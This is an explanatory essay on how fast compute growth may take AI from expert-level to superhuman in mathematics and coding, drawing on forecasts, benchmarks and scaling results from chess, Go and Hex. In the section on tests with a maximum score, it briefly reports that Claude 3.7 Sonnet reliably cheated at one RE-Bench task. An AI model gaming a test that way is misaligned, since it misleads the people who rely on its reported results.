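# Compute growth and the time AI takes to go from expert-level to superhuman in mathematics and coding

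## The question and the terms it uses

AI forecasters try to estimate how long an AI that matches human experts will take to surpass the best of them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner's play to better than any human, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) notes that within four years AI went from struggling with grade-school problems to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Models then solved more than half of the research-level problems in a set called First Proof, with varying degrees of human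 help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). They have since begun to solve previously unsolved problems.

One explanation for the difference is computing power. Developers now double the computation used for their best models several times faster than hardware improved in the years of computer chess, so progress that took decades then might take years now. The argument concerns progress from the median expert to superhuman performance. The median expert is the middle performer among people who practise a field professionally. Superhuman means better than the best human at a stated task, under stated conditions of time, cost and reliability. The interval is the calendar time between AI first matching the median expert and first being superhuman at the same task. The 49 years in chess start from beginner level, so they cover more than this interval,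 which weakens the comparison with mathematics.

### Measures of computing and of skill

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task.

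Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. At that rate, training compute grows by an order of magnitude roughly every 17 months.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given performance. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying this factor by the growth in training compute gives the growth in effective compute. 80,000 Hours uses fourfold annual growth in training compute, a little below Epoch AI's figure, and so calculates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

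Elo ratings measure playing strength, and only the differences between them matter. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 76% for a difference of 200. A chess beginner is rated about 800 and a professional about 2200.

Mathematicians and programmers have no comparable rating, but for programming the time horizon can serve as a substitute. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3.

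*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* suggests a way to connect time horizons to Elo ratings. A longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard step, and Hilton approximates the difficulty of the whole task by the difficulty of that step. He assigns the model a number m and the task a number t that grows with its length. The model then succeeds with probability m / (m + t), which is the Elo formula in another form. When a task is as long as the model's time horizon, m equals t and the model succeeds 50% of the time. Each doubling of the horizon is worth about 120 Elo points. Hilton thinks this explains the data about as well as a rival account that treats a long task as a chain of equally difficult steps. If he is right, a steadily doubling time horizon is the same kind of progress as a steadily rising chess rating.

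### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made an early and unusually explicit forecast of superhuman mathematics and coding three months after the release of GPT-4. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a hypothetical "GPT2030", the large language model to expect in 2030 if existing trends continued. GPT-4 had surprised many people, and Minerva, an earlier mathematical model, had surprised Steinhardt himself. He thought this happened because people start from the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which gives estimates that are too low when a field is moving fast. He proposed measuring the historical rate of progress instead, extending it forward, and only then considering reasons for it to slow down or speed up.

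Steinhardt combined two projections of training compute in 2030. Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated from more than 500 models to a central estimate of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected about 2.3 × 10²⁷. Steinhardt took the geometric average, 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is 15 doublings in ten years, or one every eight months.

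The estimate now looks cautious. Grok 4 was trained with a twentieth of 10²⁸ FLOP, and if training compute keeps doubling every 5.2 months, developers would close that gap in under two years. 80,000 Hours expects a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to be possible around 2028.

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He based this on how fast scores on particular tests were rising, not on the 15 doublings, and used the compute figure to work out how many copies of the model its developer could run at once. Minerva had reached 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after a gain of more than 30 points in a year, and the Metaculus forecasters' median year for AI to win an Olympiad gold medal was 2028. They expected AI to reach 80% on the APPS programming dataset by 2027, a score that Steinhardt thought would beat all but the very best humans. He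 also saw no strong reason for models to level out at human ability, least of all in a subject like mathematics, for which evolution had not specialised people.

The gold medal came in 2025, three years earlier than the median Metaculus forecast he relied on. His post uses "superhuman" more loosely than the definition above. His more precise claim about mathematics was that GPT2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, and he gave even odds that it would pass a test using theorem statements from a combinatorics journal. A model could pass that test by beating the median expert and still be well behind the best mathematicians. He also expected its independence to be limited, and his rough guess was that it could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside direction.

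### The objection that models learn shortcuts

A researcher who posts as "xuan" accepted parts of the forecast, such as faster models and many copies running in parallel, but rejected its prediction of superhuman abilities. Her objection concerned the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-4 and similar models. She cited experiments in which transformers failed to learn certain classes of formal language, and others in which they solved multi-step problems by matching fragments of patterns from training instead of learning a general procedure.

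Her explanation was that a large collection of rules of thumb can give the same answers as a general algorithm on a training set of any size, as long as the network has room to store the rules. Training then doesn't favour the algorithm. More data and compute would add rules, but the model would still fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems. This matters a great deal for mathematics, where a superhuman system has to prove things that nobody has proved before.

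Others replied that such results have little bearing on transformers as people use them, with written intermediate steps and outside tools. They also said that seven years was long enough to find a better design. Xuan agreed with the second point but said the forecast would then depend on scale and also on new algorithms, which Steinhardt had not argued for.

Later results contradict xuan's conclusion more clearly than her reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said in a *Nature* feature (Castelvecchi, 2026) that only a year earlier people had suspected a fundamental obstruction would keep language models from going beyond their training data. Bubeck has an interest in the matter, but solutions to open problems are hard to explain as recall. However, training has changed since 2023. Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model works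 through problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute. The progress therefore came partly from a new method, as xuan said it would have to, and it doesn't show whether the models have learned general algorithms or a very large stock of shortcuts.

### The argument in five premises

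No single author appears to have set out the whole argument from compute. The following reconstruction draws on Steinhardt, Hilton, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours, none of whom commits to all of it.

1. *The range width can be measured in compute and is roughly stable.* Range width is the distance between median-expert and superhuman performance, counted in doublings of compute. The premise treats the record of games as an exchange rate between computing power and skill, and assumes that something like the same rate holds for other tasks. It has the least direct support of the five.

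2. *Training compute grows much faster than computing did when machines crossed that range in games.* Chess programmers had something close to Moore's law to work with, a doubling every two years or so. A doubling time of 5.2 months is more than four times as fast.

3. *Compute drives the progress.* Epoch AI describes the story as "dominated by scale". The figures from 80,000 Hours divide the credit more evenly: if compute contributes a factor of four a year and algorithms a factor of three, then algorithms account for more than two-fifths of the yearly doublings in effective compute.

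4. *Mathematics and coding respond to compute as games did.* A program can tell who won a game of chess, and it can also tell whether a numerical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Hilton argues that where such checking is cheap and automatic, researchers have historically needed only modest effort to build superhuman systems. Asterisk's *Automating Math* points to a difference: reinforcement learning suits games because they are narrow, closed worlds in which a program can explore by trial and error. Mathematics has exact rules for proofs, but nothing like a final score for a good question or a useful theory.

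5. *The growth lasts long enough.* Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue through 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks that growth in compute may well begin to slow after 2028, as chip production and electricity become harder to expand.

Given all five, the interval equals the width of the range multiplied by the doubling time. A range of ten doublings, chosen only for illustration, would take 20 years to cross at two years per doubling and a little over four years at 5.2 months per doubling.

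Hilton expects superhuman mathematics soon without accepting this calculation. He assumes "sufficient scale", but he bases his case on checkable answers, the speed of recent progress, and two further ingredients that he considers within reach: a way to generate suitable new problems automatically, and reliable translation of informal mathematics into formal proofs that a computer checks step by step. If the range width turned out to be impossible to measure, that would invalidate the calculation above but not his forecast.

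### What "within a decade" means

For the early forecasts, the decade runs from 2023 to 2033, and for a forecast made today it runs to 2036. Steinhardt's target year of 2030 falls within both. Hilton's estimate of four to eight years from 2025 gives 2029 to 2033. About a year later, Hilton wrote that he had if anything underestimated the pace. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would far exceed humans at every mathematical task within roughly the next decade. But 80,000 Hours thinks superhuman skill in mathematics and coding is likely in a couple of years. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do now (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

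These forecasts give an arrival date, whereas the argument from compute gives a length of time. To convert one to the other, a forecaster also has to say when AI first matches the median expert. A six-year interval would end in 2031 if that happened in 2025, and in 2034 if it happens in 2028.

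## What counts as expert-level and as superhuman

The time AI takes to go from expert-level to superhuman depends on how one defines the two levels. In fields where AI has already overtaken people, choosing a different but equally reasonable definition can change the measured time by years.

Image classification is one example. In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, a task on which people had a reported error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of machine progress in five areas, dates average human performance to 2015, when a Microsoft program reached 4.94%. It defines superhuman performance as half the human error rate and dates it to 2017, so the interval is two years. If superhuman means only making fewer errors than people, the Microsoft program reached both levels at once and the interval is zero. If it means making a quarter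 fewer errors, the interval is ten months, since Microsoft had reduced its error rate to 3.6% by December 2015.

The same survey gives 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts from 1997, when the program Loki played "better than average", to 2015, when Cepheus became unbeatable. But Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Ending the count with Polaris gives about ten years. The 1997 start is also too early for expert-level play, because Loki was better than the average player, not the average professional.

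Some definitions of superhuman performance require AI to beat the best humans by a margin. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If skill rose at a steady rate, AI would take three times as long to get from the median professional to superintelligence as to get from the median professional to the best human.

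### Five dimensions of performance

Claims that an AI is "human-level" or "superhuman" usually mix together five things:

- *Strength* is how good a human the AI can beat at the task.
- *Coverage* is the share of the field's tasks for which this holds.
- *Reliability* is how often the AI succeeds at tasks of a given kind, and how often it presents a failure as a success.
- *Speed and cost* are the time and money it needs compared with a person.
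- *Robustness* is how well its performance holds up against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses.

The interval starts at the level of the median professional because how strong a program looks depends on whom it is compared with. Few people read X-rays for a living, so a program that read them worse than every radiologist would still beat more than 99% of the population.

A model's speed means little without its price, because a developer can pay more per operation to run the model faster. Steinhardt estimated that running a model k² times faster divides the total text it can produce on the same hardware by k. By that estimate, a model that works at five times human speed could work at 125 times human speed for five times the price per operation.

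### CheXNet and the radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared it with four Stanford radiologists, who had 4 to 28 years of experience, on the same 420 images. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of pneumonia cases found). The network scored 0.435, higher than three of the radiologists (0.356, 0.365 and 0.383) and lower than the fourth (0.442).

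This puts CheXNet's strength above the median of a very small group. Its lead over the radiologists' average was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084 for the difference. The confidence interval for CheXNet's own score, 0.387 to 0.481, is nearly the same as the best radiologist's, 0.390 to 0.492, so it is unclear from the study which of the two was better. Four radiologists at one university also can't represent the best in the world.

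The comparison between CheXNet and radiologists covered only one disease, although the dataset had labels for 14. The radiologists had no patient histories or side views, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. CheXNet matched experts at reading a single frontal image, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

The scoring method was also a problem. The study had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist, and the network, by agreement with the other four sets of labels. A network that diagnosed every patient correctly would have lost marks wherever the radiologists were wrong, and could have scored lower than a network that had learned to make the same mistakes. A study designed this way can show that AI has reached the level of typical experts, but it has little power to show that AI has gone far beyond them.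 This is less of a problem in mathematics, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what experts would have written.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Go programs are a hard case for the opposite reason, because their strength is beyond doubt. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network trained on games against itself with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

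Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, and while planning it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too soon. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained a new adversary, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

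The adversary itself loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. More search helped KataGo, but even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

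KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had continued their training on ring positions. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, at 65,536 visits.
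- Nine rounds of training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, produced a program that lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had seen. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that program's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.
- A Go program built on a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, had the same weakness.

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which amateurs easily learn to handle.

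KataGo is better than the best human at beating people who play normal Go, but it loses to one weak adversary that amateurs can beat. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle because they give each player a single number.

Tseng and colleagues suggest three standards for robustness. A program should not lose through blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of compute to find a winning strategy, and extra computation during play should overcome any remaining weakness. Outside games, robustness matters less for open problems in mathematics, which don't adapt to exploit a solver's weaknesses, than for software, where attackers search finished code for flaws.

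A person can still look for weaknesses in an AI model's mathematical ability. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* sets a challenge to find a problem that its author can solve but that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all fail. The author gave a 67% chance that no such problem would be found. A model with a very high average score could fail this challenge because of one odd question.

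### A system that solves one problem in ten

An AI might receive 100 open problems, ten from each of ten fields of mathematics, and solve one in each field, taking a few hours per solution. It might fail on the other ninety with no pattern that mathematicians can find. It could settle a question that has occupied experts for decades but make no progress on one they consider routine. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* expects a similar "baffling mix of capabilities and incapabilities" from further scaling of language models. Its example is a model that completes half of the familiar kinds of task that would take a person a thousand years, yet gets a simple subtraction wrong.

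Suppose that in a year, the median mathematician in each field solves one of that field's ten problems and the best specialist solves three. Neither solves any outside the field, and neither solves any within a week. These numbers are invented, but they show how the conditions decide the result:

| Task | AI | Median mathematician | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 problems, one year | 10 | 1 | 3 |
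| Ten problems in one field, one year | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten problems in one field, one week | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AI is superhuman on the full list. Within a single field, it is superhuman if the time limit is a week, but only equals the median mathematician if the limit is a year.

Running the AI again might change this. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts at a problem would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and 29 attempts with probability of about 95%. Low reliability would then mean that each solution takes more compute. But if the AI fails on the same problems every time, more attempts won't help and the specialist stays ahead.

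How the AI fails also matters. It wastes little of anyone's time if it reports that it found no proof, but experts would need months to read ninety convincing but false proofs, unless the AI wrote formal proofs that a computer could check. Nobody can tell in advance which problems the AI will solve, so a mathematician who needs one particular result would try the AI first and still need the specialist nine times out of ten.

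### Tests for mathematics

The combinatorics test that Steinhardt gave even odds is unusually concrete. Someone picks five theorem statements at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* and gives them to the model and to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. The model passes if it proves a larger share than the median faculty member and takes less than the median time on the ones it proves.

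The test covers strength and speed, but it sets no limit on cost. It also sets a low standard for a median expert, because most members of a mathematics department don't work in combinatorics and the median combinatorialist would probably do better. Five statements are also too few for a clear result. If the median faculty member proves one of the five, a model that is no better, with a 20% chance on each statement, would still prove two or more 26% of the time. A model twice as good, with a 40% chance on each, would prove fewer than two 34% of the time. A usable version would need many more statements, all from papers that appeared after the model's training.

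*Forward looking* similarly predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The paper's distinction between writing and checking is useful because a model could reach expert level at one well before the other, and each would then have its own interval from expert level to superhuman.

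### The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The best-known definition for coding comes from the AI 2027 project. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would work 900 times as fast as the company's research engineers would if they all matched the best one. The definition includes coding in every researcher's area of expertise but excludes deciding which experiments to run.

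The requirements for speed and cost lengthen the interval. Lifland's median estimate for getting from human speed and cost to the required level was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Jurkovic's was 6 months, and forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 13.5.

People who agree on the definition can still disagree about how to recognise the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic both tried to express it as a time horizon on METR's tasks at 80% reliability. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. These estimates are more than six doublings apart, or over two years at the 4.5-month doubling time they used.

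The AI Futures Project later adopted a different milestone, the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project kept this wording in its next update. The definition doesn't specify a multiple for speed or for the number of agents, and no agent has to match the best engineer, so a company might reach the milestone with a very large number of mediocre agents.

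The two descriptions of the automated coder are not quite equivalent. If AI did 90% of a company's coding and people did the rest, the company might well choose to lose the people rather than the AI, even though the AI couldn't yet do their work. The AI would then meet the second description before the first. Companies are unlikely to face this choice, so forecasters will have to judge which option they would prefer.

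People also disagree about which tasks AI must do well to count as expert-level or superhuman at coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* singles out software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and within that group, tasks that need no new ideas. AI could become superhuman at these while good engineers are still better at work that a program can't score.

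### Tests with a maximum score

Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics and coding consists of scores on tests with a fixed set of questions. Such a test can show when AI reached the level of the median expert if that expert scores somewhere in the middle. Near the top of the score range, large differences in ability produce almost no difference in score.

The Elo formula can illustrate the effect if each question counts as an opponent of the same fixed strength. A model with the same rating as the questions gets 50% of them right. Gaining 400 points raises its score to 91%, a second 400 raises it to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. On a test of 100 questions, these equal gains in skill add about 41, 8 and 1 correct answers. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which spreads the gains over a wider range of ratings, but the score still can't exceed 100%.

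Errors in a benchmark's answer key make the last few points of a score meaningless. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. When researchers reviewed the mistakes of a model with a 3.3% error rate, they found that only 43% were the model's fault. Models can also score points without doing the task. Lifland and Jurkovic had to leave out one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

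RE-Bench leaves more room for high scores than most tests, but its ceiling is also close to the best human score. The median human scores 0.66 after eight hours, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the best human would average about 1.5. The estimated maximum score averages 1.67 across the tasks. A model slightly better than the best engineer and one vastly better would therefore score within about 0.17 points of each other.

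Ratings have no maximum, so a chess program's rating can keep rising after it passes the best human. The Go results show that a highly rated program can still have a serious weakness, but ratings measure average strength well. Time horizons also have no maximum in principle, but every set of tasks has a longest task, and a horizon beyond that length is an extrapolation.

Open problems can also measure performance beyond that of the best human, and their answers can't leak into the training data. If AI solves a problem that many experts have attempted, that is direct evidence that it did something they had not managed. But some problems are open only because nobody has tried them, so a count of solutions is much more informative alongside a record of who worked on each problem and for how long.

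### Definitions for mathematics and coding

In mathematics, the task is to prove or disprove precisely stated, unsettled research-level claims from a single field. AI matches the median expert when it settles as large a share of them as the median mathematician in that field, and it is superhuman when it settles a larger share than the field's best specialist. Both comparisons allow up to a year and a budget equal to the mathematician's salary for that time. The AI must also present false proofs no more often than the mathematician does. AI is superhuman in mathematics as a whole when it is superhuman in most fields. Choosing questions and building theories are separate tasks. By this definition, the imaginary AI that solves one problem in ten matches the median expert but isn't superhuman.

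In coding, the task is to turn a written specification into software that an organisation would put into use, including changes to large existing programs and work that is hard to check automatically. It doesn't include deciding what to build. AI matches the median expert when it completes as large a share of such tasks as the median professional developer. It is superhuman when it completes a larger share than the best engineer for that type of software. In both comparisons, the AI must take no more time or money than the person, and its code must be at least as secure. This standard for superhuman AI is lower than the one for a "superhuman coder" because it doesn't require AI to be 30 times faster. Unlike an "automated coder", the AI can't make up for worse work by running more copies.

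## How far apart expert and superhuman performance lie

The argument from compute depends on how many doublings of compute separate expert from superhuman performance. Most of the evidence comes from games, where people have tested machines against human players for decades. But the usual figures are in years and start at beginner level, so a forecaster has to isolate the part from expert level upward and convert it into doublings of compute.

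### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts counts the 49 years in chess from 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating. The 1957 start is uncertain because the rating of 800 comes from an unsourced graph.

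A professional has a rating of about 2200, so most of the 49 years were spent reaching the level of a weak professional. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that pace, a program would take about 16 years to gain the 600 points between a strong master at 2250 and Kasparov at 2850.

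The expert part was much shorter in Go. AI Impacts estimates that the whole crossing took more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. But no program had beaten a professional without a handicap until AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. The expert part therefore took about two years, or less if AlphaGo was already superhuman when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It is unclear how close Fan Hui was to the median professional.

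AlphaGo's developers used new methods and far more hardware than earlier Go programmers. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, and they find that hardware costs for Go programs peaked in 2016. The short time Go programs took to go from expert to superhuman therefore doesn't show that the two levels are close in the compute they require.

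These records give no expert-to-superhuman interval for StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts about 20 years from beginner level in 1998 to high professional level in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that many observers complained AlphaStar won because it could control the game with more speed and accuracy than any human. The 2019 version could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), so some players were still better than it.

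AI crossed the human performance range on ImageNet in only three years, from 2012 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median error rate of five people, about 19%, as the untrained level. The trained level is the score of the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody classifies these images for a living, and a person with years of full-time practice might do much better, so the true range could be wider.

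AI started close to expert level in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect from photographs of the retina, but took a long time to get further. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with the average eye specialist, who finds 82% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. A 1996 program found 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, and Google's 2016 program found 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson concludes that AI became slightly superhuman after about ten years, although these programs are 20 years apart and the comparison is with typical specialists, not the best. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images in which most did no better than human graders.

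AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes a faster transition in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where AI took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to surpassing the world champion.

| Task | From | To | Years | Median expert to superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | 49 | About 16 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 | About 2 years or less |
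| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 | Not complete by 2019 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | No professionals |
| *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champion | Superhuman, 2011 | 2–3 | 2–3 years, if weaker champions count as median experts |

The interval between expert and superhuman performance is reasonably clear only in chess and Go, and it was about eight times as long in chess. Measuring it in compute instead of years might remove some of that difference.

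### Chess ratings and computing power

Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 chess programs against the logarithm of their computing power, measured as the number of positions each program could examine per second. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

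The fit uses a logarithm because a program has to look further ahead to play better, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

The range width from a strong master to Kasparov follows directly:

- The gap in rating is 2850 − 2250 = 600 points.
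- Dividing by 242 points per tenfold increase gives 2.48 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 300.
- One order of magnitude is 3.32 doublings, so the range width is about 8.2 doublings.

On the fitted line, this means going from about 70,000 positions per second to 21 million, or 8.2 doublings. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, so that increase would take nearly 18 years, close to the 16 years estimated from ratings alone.

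The statistical uncertainty in the slope gives a range of roughly 7.3 to 9.5 doublings, but the choice of starting level matters more. If the median professional were rated 2500, the gap would shrink to 350 points, or 4.8 doublings. Individual programs also typically lie about 180 points from the line. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, which corresponds to a rating of about 3090 on the line, but according to AI Impacts, no program clearly passed Kasparov until 2006.

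### Faster machines and better programs

Chess programs improved during the same decades as the hardware, so a fit to the historical record can't fully separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% of the variation to other causes, such as better algorithms. But when a better algorithm arrived together with a faster machine, the fit would count both gains as coming from computing power.

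In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) separated the effect of better programs from that of faster hardware by testing one program at different speeds. He ran 10,000 matches that pitted Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, against slower versions of itself and some older programs, and he matched each speed to the processors of a given year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop processor. In 1997, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov. Hippke estimates that better programs saved two to three orders of magnitude of computing power, about as much as it takes to go from the level of a strong master to Kasparov's.

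Hippke's test also isolates the effect of hardware. Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3400 to 2850 on a machine about 1,500 times slower, or roughly 170 points for each tenfold drop in speed. Other estimates are similar or lower. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, and *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives 30 to 60 points per doubling, or about 100 to 200 per tenfold increase.

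| Estimate for chess | Elo points per tenfold increase | Doublings for 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, machines and programs together | 242 | 8.2 |
| Deep Blue team, machines | 200 | 10 |
| Hippke, one program on different machines | About 170 | About 12 |
| Grace, machines | 100–200 | 10–20 |

The range width in chess is therefore probably ten doublings or more when the program is held fixed. This larger figure is the right one to compare with growth in effective compute, which already includes the gains from better algorithms. Using 8.2 doublings instead would count those gains twice and make the interval look too short.

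### Search during play and compute for training

Another objection is that the chess figures measure the wrong kind of compute. Positions per second measure a program's search during a game, which is closer to inference compute, but the argument relies on fast growth in training compute. Most programs in the chess record used handwritten evaluation rules, so they had hardly any training compute to measure.

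Experiments with the board game Hex suggest that training compute can replace compute used for search during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of search. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search during play at the same strength, down to no search at all.

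If that rate held in chess, 8.2 doublings of search would be worth about seven doublings of training. Nobody has shown this, and Hex on a small board is a much simpler game than chess. But the Hex result makes it less likely that the chess figure is wrong merely because it comes from search.

Jones also measured how strength grows with training compute. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and played them against one another in about 700 million matches. Between random and perfect play, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, with the same slope on every board size. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that contest two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a 120-point advantage. Jones's slope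 gives about 150 points per doubling.

### Why ratings from different games don't match

An Elo difference gives only the chance that one player beats another, which depends on the game as well as on skill. These slopes therefore don't show that Hex players improve twice as fast with compute as chess players do, or that the range in Hex is half as wide.

Suppose that one player wins 60% of single games against another, a difference of 70 points. If they instead count each best-of-nine match as one game, the better player wins 73% of the time and the difference becomes 176 points, although neither player has improved. The points gained from extra compute would rise in the same way.

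Each time a Hex board grows by one row and column, the gap between random and perfect play increases by about 500 rating points, and perfect play needs seven times as much compute. The gap between a master and a champion might be 600 points in one game and 2,000 in another, so it has to be estimated from human players' ratings in the same game, and Jones didn't measure any.

The slope differs even among games with similar training methods. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used AlphaZero to train players of Connect Four and Pentago, both games about lining up pieces. The players gained about 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute in both games. Neumann and Gros can't say why this is so much lower than in Hex. The games are different, and Jones also made his networks deeper as he made them larger, while Neumann and Gros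 kept the depth fixed.

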